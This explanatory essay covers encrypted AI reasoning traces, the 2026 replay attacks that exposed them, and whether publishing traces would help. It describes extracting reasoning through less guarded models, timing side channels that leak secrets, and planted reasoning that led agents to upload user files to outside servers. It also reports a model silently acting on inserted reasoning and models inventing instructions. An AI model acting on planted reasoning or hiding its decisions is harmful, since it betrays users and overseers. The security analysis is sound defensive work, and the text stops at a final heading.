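# Would publishing AI models' full reasoning remove the need to protect it, and what would it cost in copying?

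## What is hidden reasoning, and why do providers encrypt it?

Hidden reasoning is text that an AI model writes while working through a task and that the provider does not show to users. The leading closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all produce it. Users see either a short summary before the answer or no reasoning at all. Developers who build products on these models receive the full text only as an encrypted string, which their programs store and send back with the next request.

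The encryption has proved weaker than the companies intended. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) recovered readable reasoning from the models of all three companies. The companies could respond by publishing the reasoning, which would remove the need to steal it. But publication would also give rivals material for training their own models and expose any private or hazardous information in the text. Whether the gain in security outweighs these drawbacks depends partly on what the encryption does besides keeping the reasoning secret.

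### Between question and answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Unlike an ordinary model, which starts its answer immediately, a reasoning model first writes a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, in which it tries approaches and checks intermediate results. It then uses the trace to write the answer.

OpenAI trained o1, its first model of this kind, by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training adjusts it toward the attempts that score well. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change approach when the current one was failing. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model without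 this training, solved 12%. Accuracy also rose with the time o1 spent reasoning, so traces can get long. OpenAI tells developers to expect anything from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands.

The table uses the question "What is the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462?" to show how a trace differs from its summary. The question comes from *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, and the table condenses the summary and answer printed there. Anthropic does not print the trace, so the one in the table is invented to imitate the style.

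| Text | Content |
|---|---|
| Reasoning trace (invented) | They want the gcd. Could factor both. 462 = 2 · 3 · 7 · 11. 1071 is odd, digits add up to 9, so 1071 = 9 · 119 = 9 · 7 · 17. In common: one 3, one 7. So 21. Check it another way. 1071 − 2 · 462 = 147. 462 − 3 · 147 = 21. 147 = 7 · 21, nothing left over. 21 again, good. Euclid's method is tidier to present, skip the factoring. |
| Reasoning summary | Euclid's algorithm gives the remainders 147, 21 and 0, so the divisor is 21. |
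| Answer | The greatest common divisor is 21, with the division steps written out. |

The summary leaves out the first method, the decision to check, and the choice of what to present. At Anthropic, a separate model writes the summary, and customers pay for every token of the trace, even if they receive none of it in readable form.

A trace is also an imperfect record of how the model reached its answer. Researchers at Anthropic have cautioned that the written reasoning does not necessarily match the computation that produced the answer, and that the model may leave things out.

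### Who has shown what

OpenAI set the pattern when it released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. It published a few complete traces as examples and announced that users would otherwise see a summary written by a model. OpenAI conceded that this had disadvantages and, to make up for some of them, trained o1 to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, did the opposite in January 2025 with R1, a model that displays its whole reasoning trace. R1 is also an open-weight model. Anyone can download its trained parameters and run it, so they can see the trace without relying on a company to show it. For a while in 2025, showing the trace seemed to be becoming normal practice. Computing's *AI models are hiding their reasoning on purpose*, a 2025 news article, listed R1, Google's Gemini Flash Thinking and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as models designed to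 show their reasoning.

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with visible reasoning in February 2025, arguing that this made answers easier to understand and check. Its safety researchers had also used contradictions between a model's reasoning and its outward statements to spot possible deception. Claude 4 followed in May 2025, and its API, the interface other software uses to send requests to the model, returned summaries instead. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, resells Claude, and its *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) explains that developers received Claude 3.7 Sonnet's full reasoning, except for passages withheld in redacted blocks, while the service encrypts all of Claude 4's full reasoning. Anthropic said that summaries preserve the benefit of reasoning "while preventing misuse".

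Some large customers seem to have kept access to the full reasoning. In a mid-2026 blog post, *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna noted that access then required an enterprise agreement. Anthropic's November 2026 documentation lists no setting that returns the full reasoning. On the company's newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, even the summary is off unless a developer requests it.

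Google first removed its reasoning traces from the Gemini API but left them in AI Studio, its web workbench for developers. In 2025 it replaced those with summaries too. Developers objected in *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's forum. A Google employee replied that their case for raw reasoning made "perfect sense" and said they could imagine it becoming a critical requirement once models do more of their work, such as using tools, inside the reasoning. In another reply, Google's staff accepted that the summaries lacked the depth people needed for debugging. VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* reported that Logan Kilpatrick of Google called returning the raw text to AI Studio "something we can explore".

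Google's 2026 documentation contains no sign of a return to showing raw reasoning. Google's *Gemini thinking* says that every reasoning step includes an encrypted string and, optionally, a summary. The Japanese edition, *Gemini の思考*, describes the same arrangement for the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI's November 2026 guide, which covers GPT-6.2 Astra, repeats that the company does not expose raw reasoning. Developers must request summaries, and for the latest models they may first have to verify their organization.

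### The reasons providers give

In 2024 OpenAI said it had considered user experience, competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring the reasoning trace when deciding whether to show the trace to users. It explained only the monitoring in detail. A readable trace lets the company "read the mind" of the model, for example to catch it manipulating a user. This works only if the model can write freely, so OpenAI said it could not train the trace to follow its content policies or to please users. A trace without that training may contain content the company does not want users to see, and OpenAI concluded that it should hide the trace.

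OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that reading a model's reasoning trace for misbehavior can work far better than watching its actions and outputs alone. Monitorability, or how well a reader of the trace can detect what a model is doing or intends, is easy to damage. OpenAI found that when trainers put strong pressure directly on the trace, models can learn to hide their intent and keep misbehaving.

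Kilpatrick told developers that very few people read the reasoning in the consumer Gemini app and that hiding it made the app cleaner, according to VentureBeat. Anthropic warned in 2025 that users might find Claude's visible reasoning more detached and less personal than its answers, because the company had not given the reasoning its usual character training. Anthropic can also start sending the answer sooner when a developer switches the summary off.

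In 2024, providers cited "competitive advantage" without explaining it. They have since said explicitly that they mean distillation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a 2026 notice to developers, says that Claude's reasoning is encrypted to prevent distillation. It also cites privacy, because a trace can contain private information that encryption hides from anyone inspecting a transcript.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies routinely distill their own models to get a small, cheap model that performs nearly as well as a large one. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, reserves the word "adversarial" for covert copying, which often breaks the provider's terms of use. A copier sends the teacher many questions and trains the student to reproduce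 its outputs. Traces are attractive for this because they contain the steps as well as the result. From the answer in the table above, a student could learn how to set out one division procedure. The trace would also give it an example of factoring first, doubting the result and confirming it by a second method. The forum and Anthropic both object on safety as well as commercial grounds, because the student may acquire the teacher's abilities without the provider's safeguards.

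### Why the text leaves the provider's servers

Providers send customers reasoning that they want to keep secret because a model retains nothing from one request to the next. Someone has to store the conversation and supply it again each time. OpenAI and Google both offer to do this. The developer's program sends the identifier of the previous exchange, and the server looks up the rest.

Many programs keep the conversation history themselves. Some belong to organizations with a zero-data-retention arrangement, under which OpenAI does not store their conversations. Others manage or trim the history themselves. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green concluded that providers send the encrypted strings to the client, meaning the developer's software, for these cases, in which the client has to carry the transcript forward.

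OpenAI gives an example with two turns, a turn being one message from the user and the model's complete response to it. It runs as follows:

1. The program sends a request to inspect a collection of code and identify the likely bug. It also instructs OpenAI not to store the exchange.
2. The model writes its trace. It might suspect one file, clear it, and settle on another. OpenAI's server encrypts the trace and returns this encrypted reasoning block together with a readable answer.
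3. The program saves both in its own copy of the conversation. The user now asks for a patch, and the program adds that message at the end.
4. The program sends back everything: the first request, the encrypted block, the first answer and the new message. The server checks and decrypts the block and places the trace in the model's context, the text from which the model works. The model can then write the patch with its earlier search in view, including the file it had cleared.

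If the program left out the block at step 4, the model would have only its visible answer to work from and might search the code again. Anthropic warns developers that dropping blocks can considerably increase the number of tokens a model writes. OpenAI's older models ignored reasoning from earlier turns unless a developer changed the setting, but GPT-5.6 and its sister models reuse it by default.

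The block matters most when a model stops halfway to use a tool. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* gives the example of a user who asks for the status of flight AA100 and, if it is delayed, for a taxi two hours before departure. The model cannot look up flights itself, so it requests the lookup and stops. The developer's program looks up the flight and reports that it now leaves at noon. The model then resumes and requests a taxi for ten. Google compares the encrypted block to a "save state" that lets the model continue its reasoning from where it stopped. If a program using a Gemini 3 model does not return a required block, Google's server rejects the request.

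### Three jobs in one string

Panfilov and colleagues identify three functions of the encrypted block: confidentiality, integrity and statelessness. These are easy to confuse because a single string performs all three.

Confidentiality means that only the provider can read the trace. Encryption achieves this by turning the text into characters that make no sense without a key, which the provider keeps secret. The competitive and privacy reasons for hiding traces both depend on confidentiality.

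Integrity means that nobody can alter the trace without the provider noticing. A model continues from its earlier reasoning, so a person who could rewrite that reasoning could steer what the model does next. The block carries an authentication code, a short value computed from the contents and a secret key. If anyone changes the contents, the code no longer matches. Green tried altering the encrypted parts of blocks from OpenAI and Anthropic and got an error each time.

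Statelessness means that the provider doesn't have to store the trace between requests, because the client sends it back. This saves the provider storage costs and lets customers insist that it keep no records. Statelessness doesn't require secrecy, since a trace in plain English would work just as well if the client returned it.

A provider can have some of confidentiality, integrity and statelessness without having all three. It could sign a readable trace by attaching an authentication code, which would provide integrity and statelessness without confidentiality. If it kept the trace on its own servers instead, it would give up only statelessness. Plain-text release, which means giving the full, unencrypted trace to whoever made the request, gives up confidentiality by definition but doesn't determine whether the provider has the other two.

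The authentication code proves that the provider's server made the block, but not that the block belongs to the conversation, account or model in which it appears. Sending a genuine block back somewhere else is called replay. To reject replayed blocks, a provider needs binding, which ties each block to its user, its conversation and its position there. Panfilov and colleagues found that in July 2026 most of the APIs they studied allowed blocks to move widely. This was convenient for customers who switched models mid-conversation, but it also made that year's attacks possible. OpenAI and Anthropic now bind the blocks of their newest models more tightly.

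### Who would receive a published trace

"Publishing the reasoning" could mean giving it to the paying developer, to the people who use the developer's app, or to everyone.

Plain-text release gives the reasoning first to developers, meaning whoever holds the account and sends the request. Anyone who can open an account qualifies, including rival AI companies, and Anthropic reports that distillers operate thousands of fake accounts. A provider could restrict the release to customers it has vetted, as appears to have happened under the enterprise agreements that McCanna mentioned.

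An app's end users see only the reasoning that its developer chooses to display. If a travel company builds a booking assistant on Gemini, for example, it may have good reason to read the traces itself but show customers none of them, since a trace can contain the company's confidential instructions to the model or the contents of an internal document. In ChatGPT and the Gemini app, the provider is also the developer, so it decides what users see.

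A trace is released to the public when people who never sent a request can read it. OpenAI did this with a handful of traces from o1. Panfilov and colleagues observe that developers often post logs of their sessions online, so some traces released only to developers would still become public.

The providers' reasons for secrecy apply differently to these groups. Clutter and an impersonal tone are problems for end users. Kilpatrick saw little use for raw reasoning in the consumer app but told developers that its value to them was clear. Distillation becomes a problem as soon as developers can read the reasoning, because a developer may be the one copying the model.

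## How has encrypted reasoning failed in practice?

In 2026, outsiders recovered hidden reasoning without breaking any encryption. They replayed the encrypted reasoning to the provider's own servers, which decrypted it. The weakness was discovered in stages, starting with a hobby project.

### Blocks that worked in any account

The cryptographer Matthew Green came across encrypted reasoning by accident in May 2026, when he was connecting an AI agent to Claude and got an error about a signature in a "thinking" block. He could not alter a block without causing an error, so he tried moving one. He reports in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's servers both accepted old blocks out of order, in new conversations, and in conversations under a different account. OpenAI also let him move blocks from one model to another, while Anthropic was stricter about this.

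Green inferred that each company probably encrypts all its customers' reasoning with a single key, since a block from one account would be unreadable in another if every account had its own key. A shared key matters most to customers with a zero-data-retention arrangement. The same key, which Green says changes infrequently, protects all their reasoning, and anyone who obtained it could read any block they had, from any customer.

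A server can accept a block without the model using it. Most of the blocks Green replayed had no visible effect, but a few clearly did. In one test, he had a model reason about a social security number, then replayed the block in a new conversation under another account. GPT-5.5 produced the same number, although nobody had mentioned it in that conversation.

Green then tried a more damaging attack, which was to make a model reveal a secret from its reasoning. He told the model to think about the secret but leave it out of its answer, then replayed the reasoning block in a second conversation and tried to get the model to disclose it. The model mostly followed its original instructions, even in the second conversation. Green remained convinced that some request would work and wrote that he was publishing partly so that someone else could look for it.

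### Reading a secret from the length of the reasoning

Encryption hides a text's content but usually not its length. Providers also report how many reasoning tokens they charge for, and anyone can time a model's response. Green tested whether these measurements could reveal a secret. Security researchers call a leak through such by-products of a computation a side channel.

The secret was one byte, which is eight bits, each 0 or 1. The model had instructions never to reveal the secret, and it did not do so in its visible answers. But it could still use the secret in its hidden reasoning. Green set tasks that needed far more reasoning if a particular bit was 1 than if it was 0, so the length of the reasoning indicated the bit's value. He ran 80 trials, ten for each bit. Response times gave a very similar signal, which widens the risk because a person using an ordinary chat window can time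 the responses without seeing any blocks or token counts.

Stealing data this way is slow. At ten requests per bit, a 20-character password would take 1,600 requests. Green did extract secrets placed in an application's instructions, as a developer might do. He also hoped to recover the providers' confidential instructions to their models, but concluded that GPT and Claude models have none when a developer uses them through the API. When he pressed the models for such instructions anyway, they made up plausible ones.

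Better encryption would not stop this leak, because the amount of reasoning is what gives information away. Green's only suggestion was that a model should decide, before it starts reasoning about something, whether it may do so, but he recognized that this decision often takes reasoning too.

Green reported both findings to the companies through their bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. OpenAI called his report unreproducible, and he sent his scripts too late. Anthropic told him it saw no security implications in replay or side channels, though it might add a warning to its developer documentation. Panfilov and colleagues later attributed this view to "the providers", but in Green's account only Anthropic expressed it. Green said Anthropic's decision was fine, given how little he had been able to do with the blocks. He still advised both companies to stop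 blocks from working across conversations and accounts, without waiting for someone to find a harmful use.

### From replay to readable text

Panfilov and colleagues had found one by early July. A difference between models from the same company let them succeed where Green had not.

Once the server decrypts a block of reasoning for a model to continue from, only the model's training and the provider's filters keep the user from seeing it. Providers train their most capable models to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning and check what those models write, but cheaper, faster models often lack this protection. Nothing in a block tied it to the user, conversation or model it came from, so a less guarded model would accept a stronger model's block as its own earlier reasoning. The researchers could then get the less guarded model to disclose the text, despite the stronger model's protections.

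The problem affected most of the models tested. In July 2026, every Google model accepted reasoning from every other Google model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted reasoning from all the earlier generations in the test, although the older models could not use reasoning from GPT-5.6. Anthropic's models accepted one another's reasoning, except that only Fable 5 could use Fable 5's reasoning. So at least one company could already restrict a model's reasoning to that model, but had not done so for its other models.

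Panfilov and colleagues estimated the cost of recovering 10,000 traces this way, each up to 12,000 tokens long, at about $720. A provider watching its best model for suspicious requests might also miss the attack, because the request that disclosed the text went to a different model. If the block came from a log that another developer had posted online, the attacker never had to query the best model.

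The researchers had no original to compare with the text they recovered, so they needed some assurance that it was genuine. A model pressed to disclose a hidden text may write a convincing substitute, as Green's experience with invented instructions shows.

The researchers checked the recovered traces against the token counts that providers report for billing. They had models from all three companies solve 120 programming problems from Codeforces, a competition website, then recovered the traces and counted the tokens in each. For most problems the two counts were close, so those traces are unlikely to be summaries or fragments, which would usually be shorter.

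A matching length doesn't show that the words match, since a loose paraphrase could also run to 9,000 tokens. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot verify every token. Their study of public logs offers some further evidence that the recovered text is accurate. Most of the passwords, names and other sensitive items they recovered from encrypted blocks also appeared in the readable part of the same session, and a model making up text would be very unlikely to produce the same password by chance.

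### Secrets in public logs

Developers often publish logs of their work with AI agents, programs in which a model carries out a long task, such as repairing software, largely on its own. Researchers post them so others can check their results. The logs contain the visible conversation and, unless someone has removed them, the encrypted blocks of reasoning.

Because blocks worked in any account, a stranger could get the provider to decrypt blocks from someone else's log. To see what this would expose, Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 public sessions with Claude, GPT and Gemini models from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and data. The sessions contained 315,320 blocks that the researchers could decode. A language model then read each recovered trace and flagged possible privacy breaches.

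| What they counted | Number | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks with at least one leak | 1,028 | 315,320 blocks | 0.3% |
| Sessions with at least one leak | 328 | 6,708 sessions | 4.9% |
| Sensitive items missing from the visible chat | 64 | 704 items from genuine users | 9.1% |

The rate for sessions is much higher than the rate for blocks because a session had 47 blocks on average, and a single leak in any of them counts. The session rate is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to post a log. About one log in twenty contained something sensitive in its hidden reasoning.

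Some of this information belonged to made-up people, because the collection included runs from benchmarks (standard tests of AI models), some of which give the model an invented person to help. In one, Claude booked a flight for a fictional Alex Green and went over the character's private details in its reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues therefore counted genuine users separately. From those users' sessions, they recovered 62 API keys (codes that give a program access to an online service, often at the owner's expense), 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private keys. They also found 30 personal email addresses, 36 postal addresses and 130 names.

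Only the encrypted blocks exposed the 64 items in the table's last row. The other 640 were also in the readable chat, so anyone who opened the log could have found them without decrypting anything. The extra harm from the blocks was therefore much smaller than the headline totals suggest, but it was also the harm users could do least to prevent. Panfilov and colleagues offer two explanations for the 64 items. The model may have drawn on its memory of the user, or the user may have deleted the information from the visible text before posting the log. A third possibility is that the decoding model made some of them up, as nobody can check these items against the visible chat.

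The second explanation shows why a careful user could still leak a password. Suppose a developer wants to share a session that contains a password. The developer replaces every instance in the log with X's, then searches again and finds none. But if the model mentioned the password in its reasoning, a copy remains inside a block, where it looks like random characters and the search can't find it. The developer can't cut it out either, because the server rejects any block that has been changed. The only safe course is to delete whole blocks, and anyone who later resumes the session must then do without the reasoning in them.

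Asking the model to remove sensitive data could create another copy of it. When users told an agent to anonymize a session, the model reread the history and listed in its hidden reasoning the values it had to remove. In one published log, a user wanted to prepare code for release on GitHub. GPT-5.2 Codex went through the API keys that had to be removed first, which put another copy of them in an encrypted block.

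Panfilov and colleagues expect private logs, such as those companies keep from live services, to contain more secrets than public ones. This is plausible, because people tend to publish sessions they consider harmless, but the researchers did not test it. They deleted the secrets they found after automatically classifying and counting them, and before publishing they warned the AI providers, as well as Microsoft (which owns GitHub) and Hugging Face. They advise anyone releasing logs to remove every reasoning block if the agent had access to anything private.

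### Instructions that users could not see

Attackers can steal encrypted blocks to learn what a model has already thought, and they can also plant a block to influence what it does next. Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that a model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model carries it out. The instruction is normally in plain text, so a watchful person or a filter might spot it, but neither can read an instruction inside an encrypted block.

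The authentication code on the block does not prevent this attack, because the attacker does not need to alter a genuine block. The attacker gets a model to write reasoning that includes the instruction, and the server encrypts and authenticates that reasoning as usual. When the block appears in another person's session, its code is valid, and the model treats the contents as its own earlier thinking.

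In their first demonstration, Panfilov and colleagues produced a block in which a small OpenAI model had accepted that it should back up presentations to an outside address. They put the block into a session with the much more capable GPT-5.6 Sol and asked for a script to add a closing slide to a presentation, without mentioning backups. The script added the slide and also uploaded the file to the outside address.

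Their second demonstration used a long research task in which an agent spends many hours improving another model. Such a run is expensive to repeat, so someone may prefer to download a published log and continue from where it stopped. Near the end of such a log, the researchers planted reasoning about keeping notes on the research method and sending them to an outside server. When they resumed the run as a victim would, Claude Opus 4.7 kept the notes in a file and uploaded it after every change.

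These demonstrations show that the attack can work, but not how often it would. The victim also has to bring in a stranger's block, most obviously by resuming a session that someone else has published. Green had warned that a carelessly built chat application might also let a malicious user insert a block into the conversation, and he told developers to check what their users send. Only the instruction was invisible. Anyone who read the script could see the upload command, although they could not have discovered where it came from. In a long run with little human attention, nobody may read the script that closely.

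### The campaign that OpenAI disclosed

While Panfilov and colleagues were running their tests, other people were extracting reasoning from OpenAI's models on a larger scale. OpenAI disclosed this on 30 September 2026. According to its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the earliest activity dated from the first week of July, and the operators manipulated the models into reproducing protected reasoning in readable form, without breaking the encryption or getting into stored conversations.

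Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI first saw low-level activity on 1 July. It grew gradually until 24 and 25 July, when 4,000 users sent 16,000 prompts that fitted the same pattern. By 28 July the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000, and OpenAI says it "fully disrupted" the operation that day.

The prompts sent on 24 and 25 July averaged four per user. Spreading requests this way makes each account look ordinary, so a provider has to notice what thousands of accounts have in common. These figures count only prompts and users, so they don't show how many complete traces the operators obtained.

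The campaign was possible because a block from one conversation remained usable in another, the same flaw that Panfilov and colleagues identified. OpenAI called the method "novel". Getting the models to write out the reasoning in full may have been new, but Green had told the company in the spring that blocks could move between conversations and accounts, and OpenAI had called his report unreproducible. The campaign began about a month after he published his findings, though nothing shows that its operators had read them. Two groups turned replay into a way of reading hidden reasoning within weeks of each other, which suggests that the step was not hard. OpenAI said that other companies' models had the same vulnerability and that it had shared information about the incident with groups including the Frontier Model Forum.

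OpenAI could not tell whether all the activity was connected. It attributed a "core cluster" to individuals working on behalf of Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the open-weight Kimi models. Johnson notes that OpenAI cited no technical evidence for this and declined to give more information "for security reasons". OpenAI may well have evidence it does not want to reveal, since explaining how it identified the operators would help others avoid detection, but outsiders cannot check the attribution.

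Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reported the accusation on the same day. Neither article contains a reply from Moonshot, though Johnson had asked the company for comment. Moonshot had denied an earlier, more general suspicion that it had distilled other companies' models, which critics raised after it released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Kimi's business with corporate customers, said on 21 July that K3's improvement came from original work on the model's architecture and not from copying existing models (林, 2026, *新模型爆火，月之暗面首次回应模型蒸馏、暂停新客订阅等质疑*, in China's Southern Metropolis Daily). Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had also posted that distillation could not account for K3's performance.

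Huang's denial came ten weeks before OpenAI's accusation and doesn't rebut it, because a company could build a strong model by its own methods and still collect a rival's reasoning for the next one. But K3 was already out when the campaign peaked on 24 and 25 July, so the reasoning collected then cannot have helped to train it.

OpenAI's accusation against Moonshot was also one of a series. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese companies Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax. On 9 September, China's Ministry of Commerce responded to separate allegations by US authorities, saying that they lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation was a common and neutral technique. OpenAI made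 its accusation three weeks later, so the ministry was not responding to it on Moonshot's behalf.

### After the patches

OpenAI banned the accounts involved, tightened its sign-up controls and fixed the bug that let users read encrypted reasoning by carrying it from one conversation into another. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged the report from Panfilov and colleagues. The attacks then stopped working, and by August 2026 the researchers could no longer reproduce their results on the 120 programming problems. In October the security company Xint reported a further weakness in the protection of encrypted reasoning.

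The patches made blocks harder to misuse, but a model still has to read its earlier reasoning to continue from it. Even if a provider ties every block to one user, one conversation and one model, that user can still try to get the model to repeat what it has read. This is harder than going through a less guarded model, because the attacker has to overcome the stronger model's training and the filters on its output. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that encrypted reasoning can never be more than "semi-hidden" unless the model can resist every such attempt, and they advise users not to rely on it to keep anything confidential.

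## Which of these failures would plain text remove?

If encryption can only partly hide a model's reasoning, providers could publish it as plain text, and nobody would need to steal it. Users could search their own logs for passwords before sharing them, and anyone resuming a stranger's session could spot an instruction that didn't belong there.

Users have a particular reason to object to the encrypted blocks, which often contain their own data in a form they can't read. McCanna looked for Claude's reasoning in session logs saved on disk and found a 600-character signature but no text. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that a design which hides users' data from them but lets others extract it "provides neither privacy nor security".

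### Who argues for publication

Panfilov and colleagues ask whether providers should encrypt reasoning at all, and find evidence on both sides. Encryption lets a model think about harmful material without passing it on, but it also conceals planted instructions and causes privacy leaks that users can hardly detect. On safety grounds alone, leaving aside distillation, they would prefer to give users the unredacted reasoning, because many more people could then monitor the models. However, they suggest only that providers might eventually stop encrypting the reasoning of models that are no longer at the frontier.

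Luca Beurer-Kellner, one of Panfilov's co-authors, put the case more sharply in a post for the security company Snyk about their work, writing that the attack surface exists only because providers conceal reasoning while leaving clients to store it. A provider could change either condition. If it kept the traces on its own servers and sent the client only an identifier, there would be no block to steal, and the provider would not have to publish anything. His claim also fits stolen reasoning better than planted reasoning, since a client that stores a readable trace can still alter it or swap it for another. Beurer-Kellner ends by calling the question of encryption open.

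In a June 2026 Hacker News thread started by 0o_MrPatrick_o0, a user called irthomasthomas refused to use or recommend any model with hidden reasoning. The user argued that an attacker could plant a secret objective in the reasoning that the summary might not show, and that customers couldn't tell whether they were paying for reasoning that made no progress. Several other commenters said companies hide the reasoning to keep competitors from training on it.

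Schneier (2026) shared the paper with readers of a security blog in *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces*. Of the seven comments on the post, one accused the providers of not understanding the basics of encryption, and another found it odd that companies built on other people's material would worry about theft. None called for publishing the reasoning.

The debate includes critics of secrecy and supporters of partial openness, but nobody in it defends the full argument that publication would leave providers with nothing to protect. Considering each failure separately shows that parts of this argument are still right.

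### Theft

Releasing the reasoning as plain text would end its theft, because copiers would receive it with every answer. They would no longer have to extract each trace from a weaker model.

The provider would also lose one way of noticing copiers. Anthropic tells developers that several of its recent models may refuse requests that try to extract their internal reasoning, and that these refusals are labeled "reasoning_extraction". If every answer came with its full trace, copiers would have no reason to send such requests, and the provider would have to recognize copiers by the number and pattern of their ordinary questions.

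Publishing the reasoning leaves no encryption key to steal, which is one clear security gain. That matters if, as Green inferred in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, one key protected all of a company's customers. A provider that only signed its traces would still have a secret key. A thief could use that key to forge reasoning, which is serious, but not to read anything.

### Secrets in shared logs

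A readable trace lets a careful user find and remove a password that an encrypted block would have hidden. How much this would help depends on how many users are careful, and the figures from Panfilov and colleagues suggest that many are not. Most of the sensitive items they recovered from real users' reasoning also appeared in the readable chat, where the users could have removed them but didn't.

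In that sample, plain text would have mattered mainly for the 64 items that appeared only in the reasoning, and it could have made them safer or more exposed. A user who had deleted a password from the chat would probably have searched the trace too. But some items may have come from the model's memory of the user, and it is hard to search for an old address without knowing that the model brought it up. If the user missed it, anyone who opened the log could read it without an attack.

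The patches have also strengthened the alternative to plain text. According to Anthropic, a reasoning block from Claude Mythos 5.2, Fable 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5 now works only for the account that created it or a linked account, such as one in the same organization. If a stranger sends such a block, the server drops it and continues. As long as this check works, a password left in the block is useless to the stranger.

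When encrypted blocks are bound to accounts, only the account's owner can still try to coax the text out of the model, and in most cases the owner supplied the private data. Binding therefore deals with most of the privacy problem, but a provider's own customers can still try to extract reasoning it wants to keep from them. A user who forgets to clean a log is safer if it contains an encrypted and bound block than if it contains plain text.

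Neither approach helps with blocks that people have already posted. Panfilov and colleagues advise providers to retire the old keys and refuse every block made with them. Customers could then no longer resume old sessions with their reasoning intact, unless the provider reissued the blocks.

### Planted instructions

An instruction in a readable trace is open to inspection by a person or a filter. The model may follow it all the same.

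*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) gives an example from DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning is readable. A user asked a neutral question that called for a list of historical figures. The researchers inserted a passage into R1's reasoning that told it to leave out Abraham Lincoln and described this as the model's own decision, not the user's request. R1 then repeated that the decision was its own and planned a list that would omit Lincoln while "still being historically significant". Its answer was calm and neutral, and did not disclose the decision.

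A single example can't show how often this would happen, but it fits the two demonstrations by Panfilov and colleagues, in which models acted on planted reasoning as if it were their own. Commenting on their paper, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that models appear to treat their own traces as "sacrosanct" and are much more likely to follow instructions that get into them. Nobody has measured that difference in the demonstrations, so his claim remains an impression.

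In the Lincoln case, someone who saw only the answer might not notice the omission and would have no way to explain it. Reading the trace would reveal the reason at once. Few people will read every trace of a long run, but a company could run its own software filter over the reasoning if the text weren't encrypted. This is probably the largest practical benefit of plain text against planted instructions.

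The same would apply to instructions from web pages. irthomasthomas worried that an agent might read a hostile page during its hidden reasoning and then send private data to an outside address. Other users replied that the developer's program carries out the agent's tool calls, so the developer would see them. That is true of many tools, but irthomasthomas pointed out that some, such as Gemini's Google search, run on the provider's servers. A provider could answer this objection by listing those calls for the customer, without publishing any reasoning.

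### Length and timing

Green also found that the amount of reasoning can reveal a secret. Plain text would not prevent this when an app hides the trace from its end users. For example, the travel company's developers might receive every trace in full and show customers none of them, but a customer could still time the booking assistant's replies to work out a password in its instructions, one bit at a time.

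If the company displayed the traces, the customer wouldn't need to infer the secret from timing. A model that keeps a secret out of its answers may still write it down in its reasoning, as happened in Green's tests, so publishing the traces to end users would let secrets leak faster.

In return, plain text would let developers see when a customer keeps getting the model to do calculations with a password, and block that customer. An encrypted block shows them only how long the model reasoned.

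### Why readable reasoning still needs a signature

Unsigned plain text would allow an attack that encrypted blocks already prevent. If the server accepts any text as the model's earlier reasoning, the client can write that text itself. An attacker could then plant an instruction by typing it into a log, without needing a genuine block from a model.

A customer could also forge reasoning in their own conversation to get around the model's safety training. Panfilov and colleagues mention the possibility of inserting thoughts in which the model has already agreed to a harmful request. The model would then continue as if it had decided to help.

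Protecting the reasoning alone would still let developers edit the rest of the conversation, including the model's earlier answers. But if Willison is right about how much models rely on their own traces, forged reasoning is more useful to an attacker than a forged answer. Anthropic has also been restricting other edits. Its models from Claude 4.6 onward reject requests in which the developer has written the beginning of the model's answer. On models with what it calls preserved thinking, Anthropic ties each reasoning block to the instructions, tools and messages that came before it.

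Protecting a text from changes doesn't require hiding it. The provider can compute the authentication code, or MAC, from a readable trace r and its secret key K:

t = MAC(K, r)

It sends r and t to the client together and checks the code when they come back. Anyone can read r, but nobody without K can work out a valid code for a different text.

Anthropic calls the corresponding field a "signature", but Green tested it and found no true digital signature. Only someone with the secret key can check an authentication code, while anyone can check a true digital signature using a public key. If a published trace had a digital signature, a researcher who downloaded it could confirm that it came from the provider and that nobody had edited it since.

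Signing alone doesn't stop replay, because an attacker could still copy a trace and its genuine code into someone else's log. The provider can prevent this by including the context c, meaning the account and the conversation so far, in the calculation:

t = MAC(K, r, c)

The copied block then fails verification, because the server computes the code with a different c. But a valid code doesn't show that the content is trustworthy. If a hostile web page misleads the model during a user's own session, the resulting trace will still be correctly signed and bound.

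### What has already been tried

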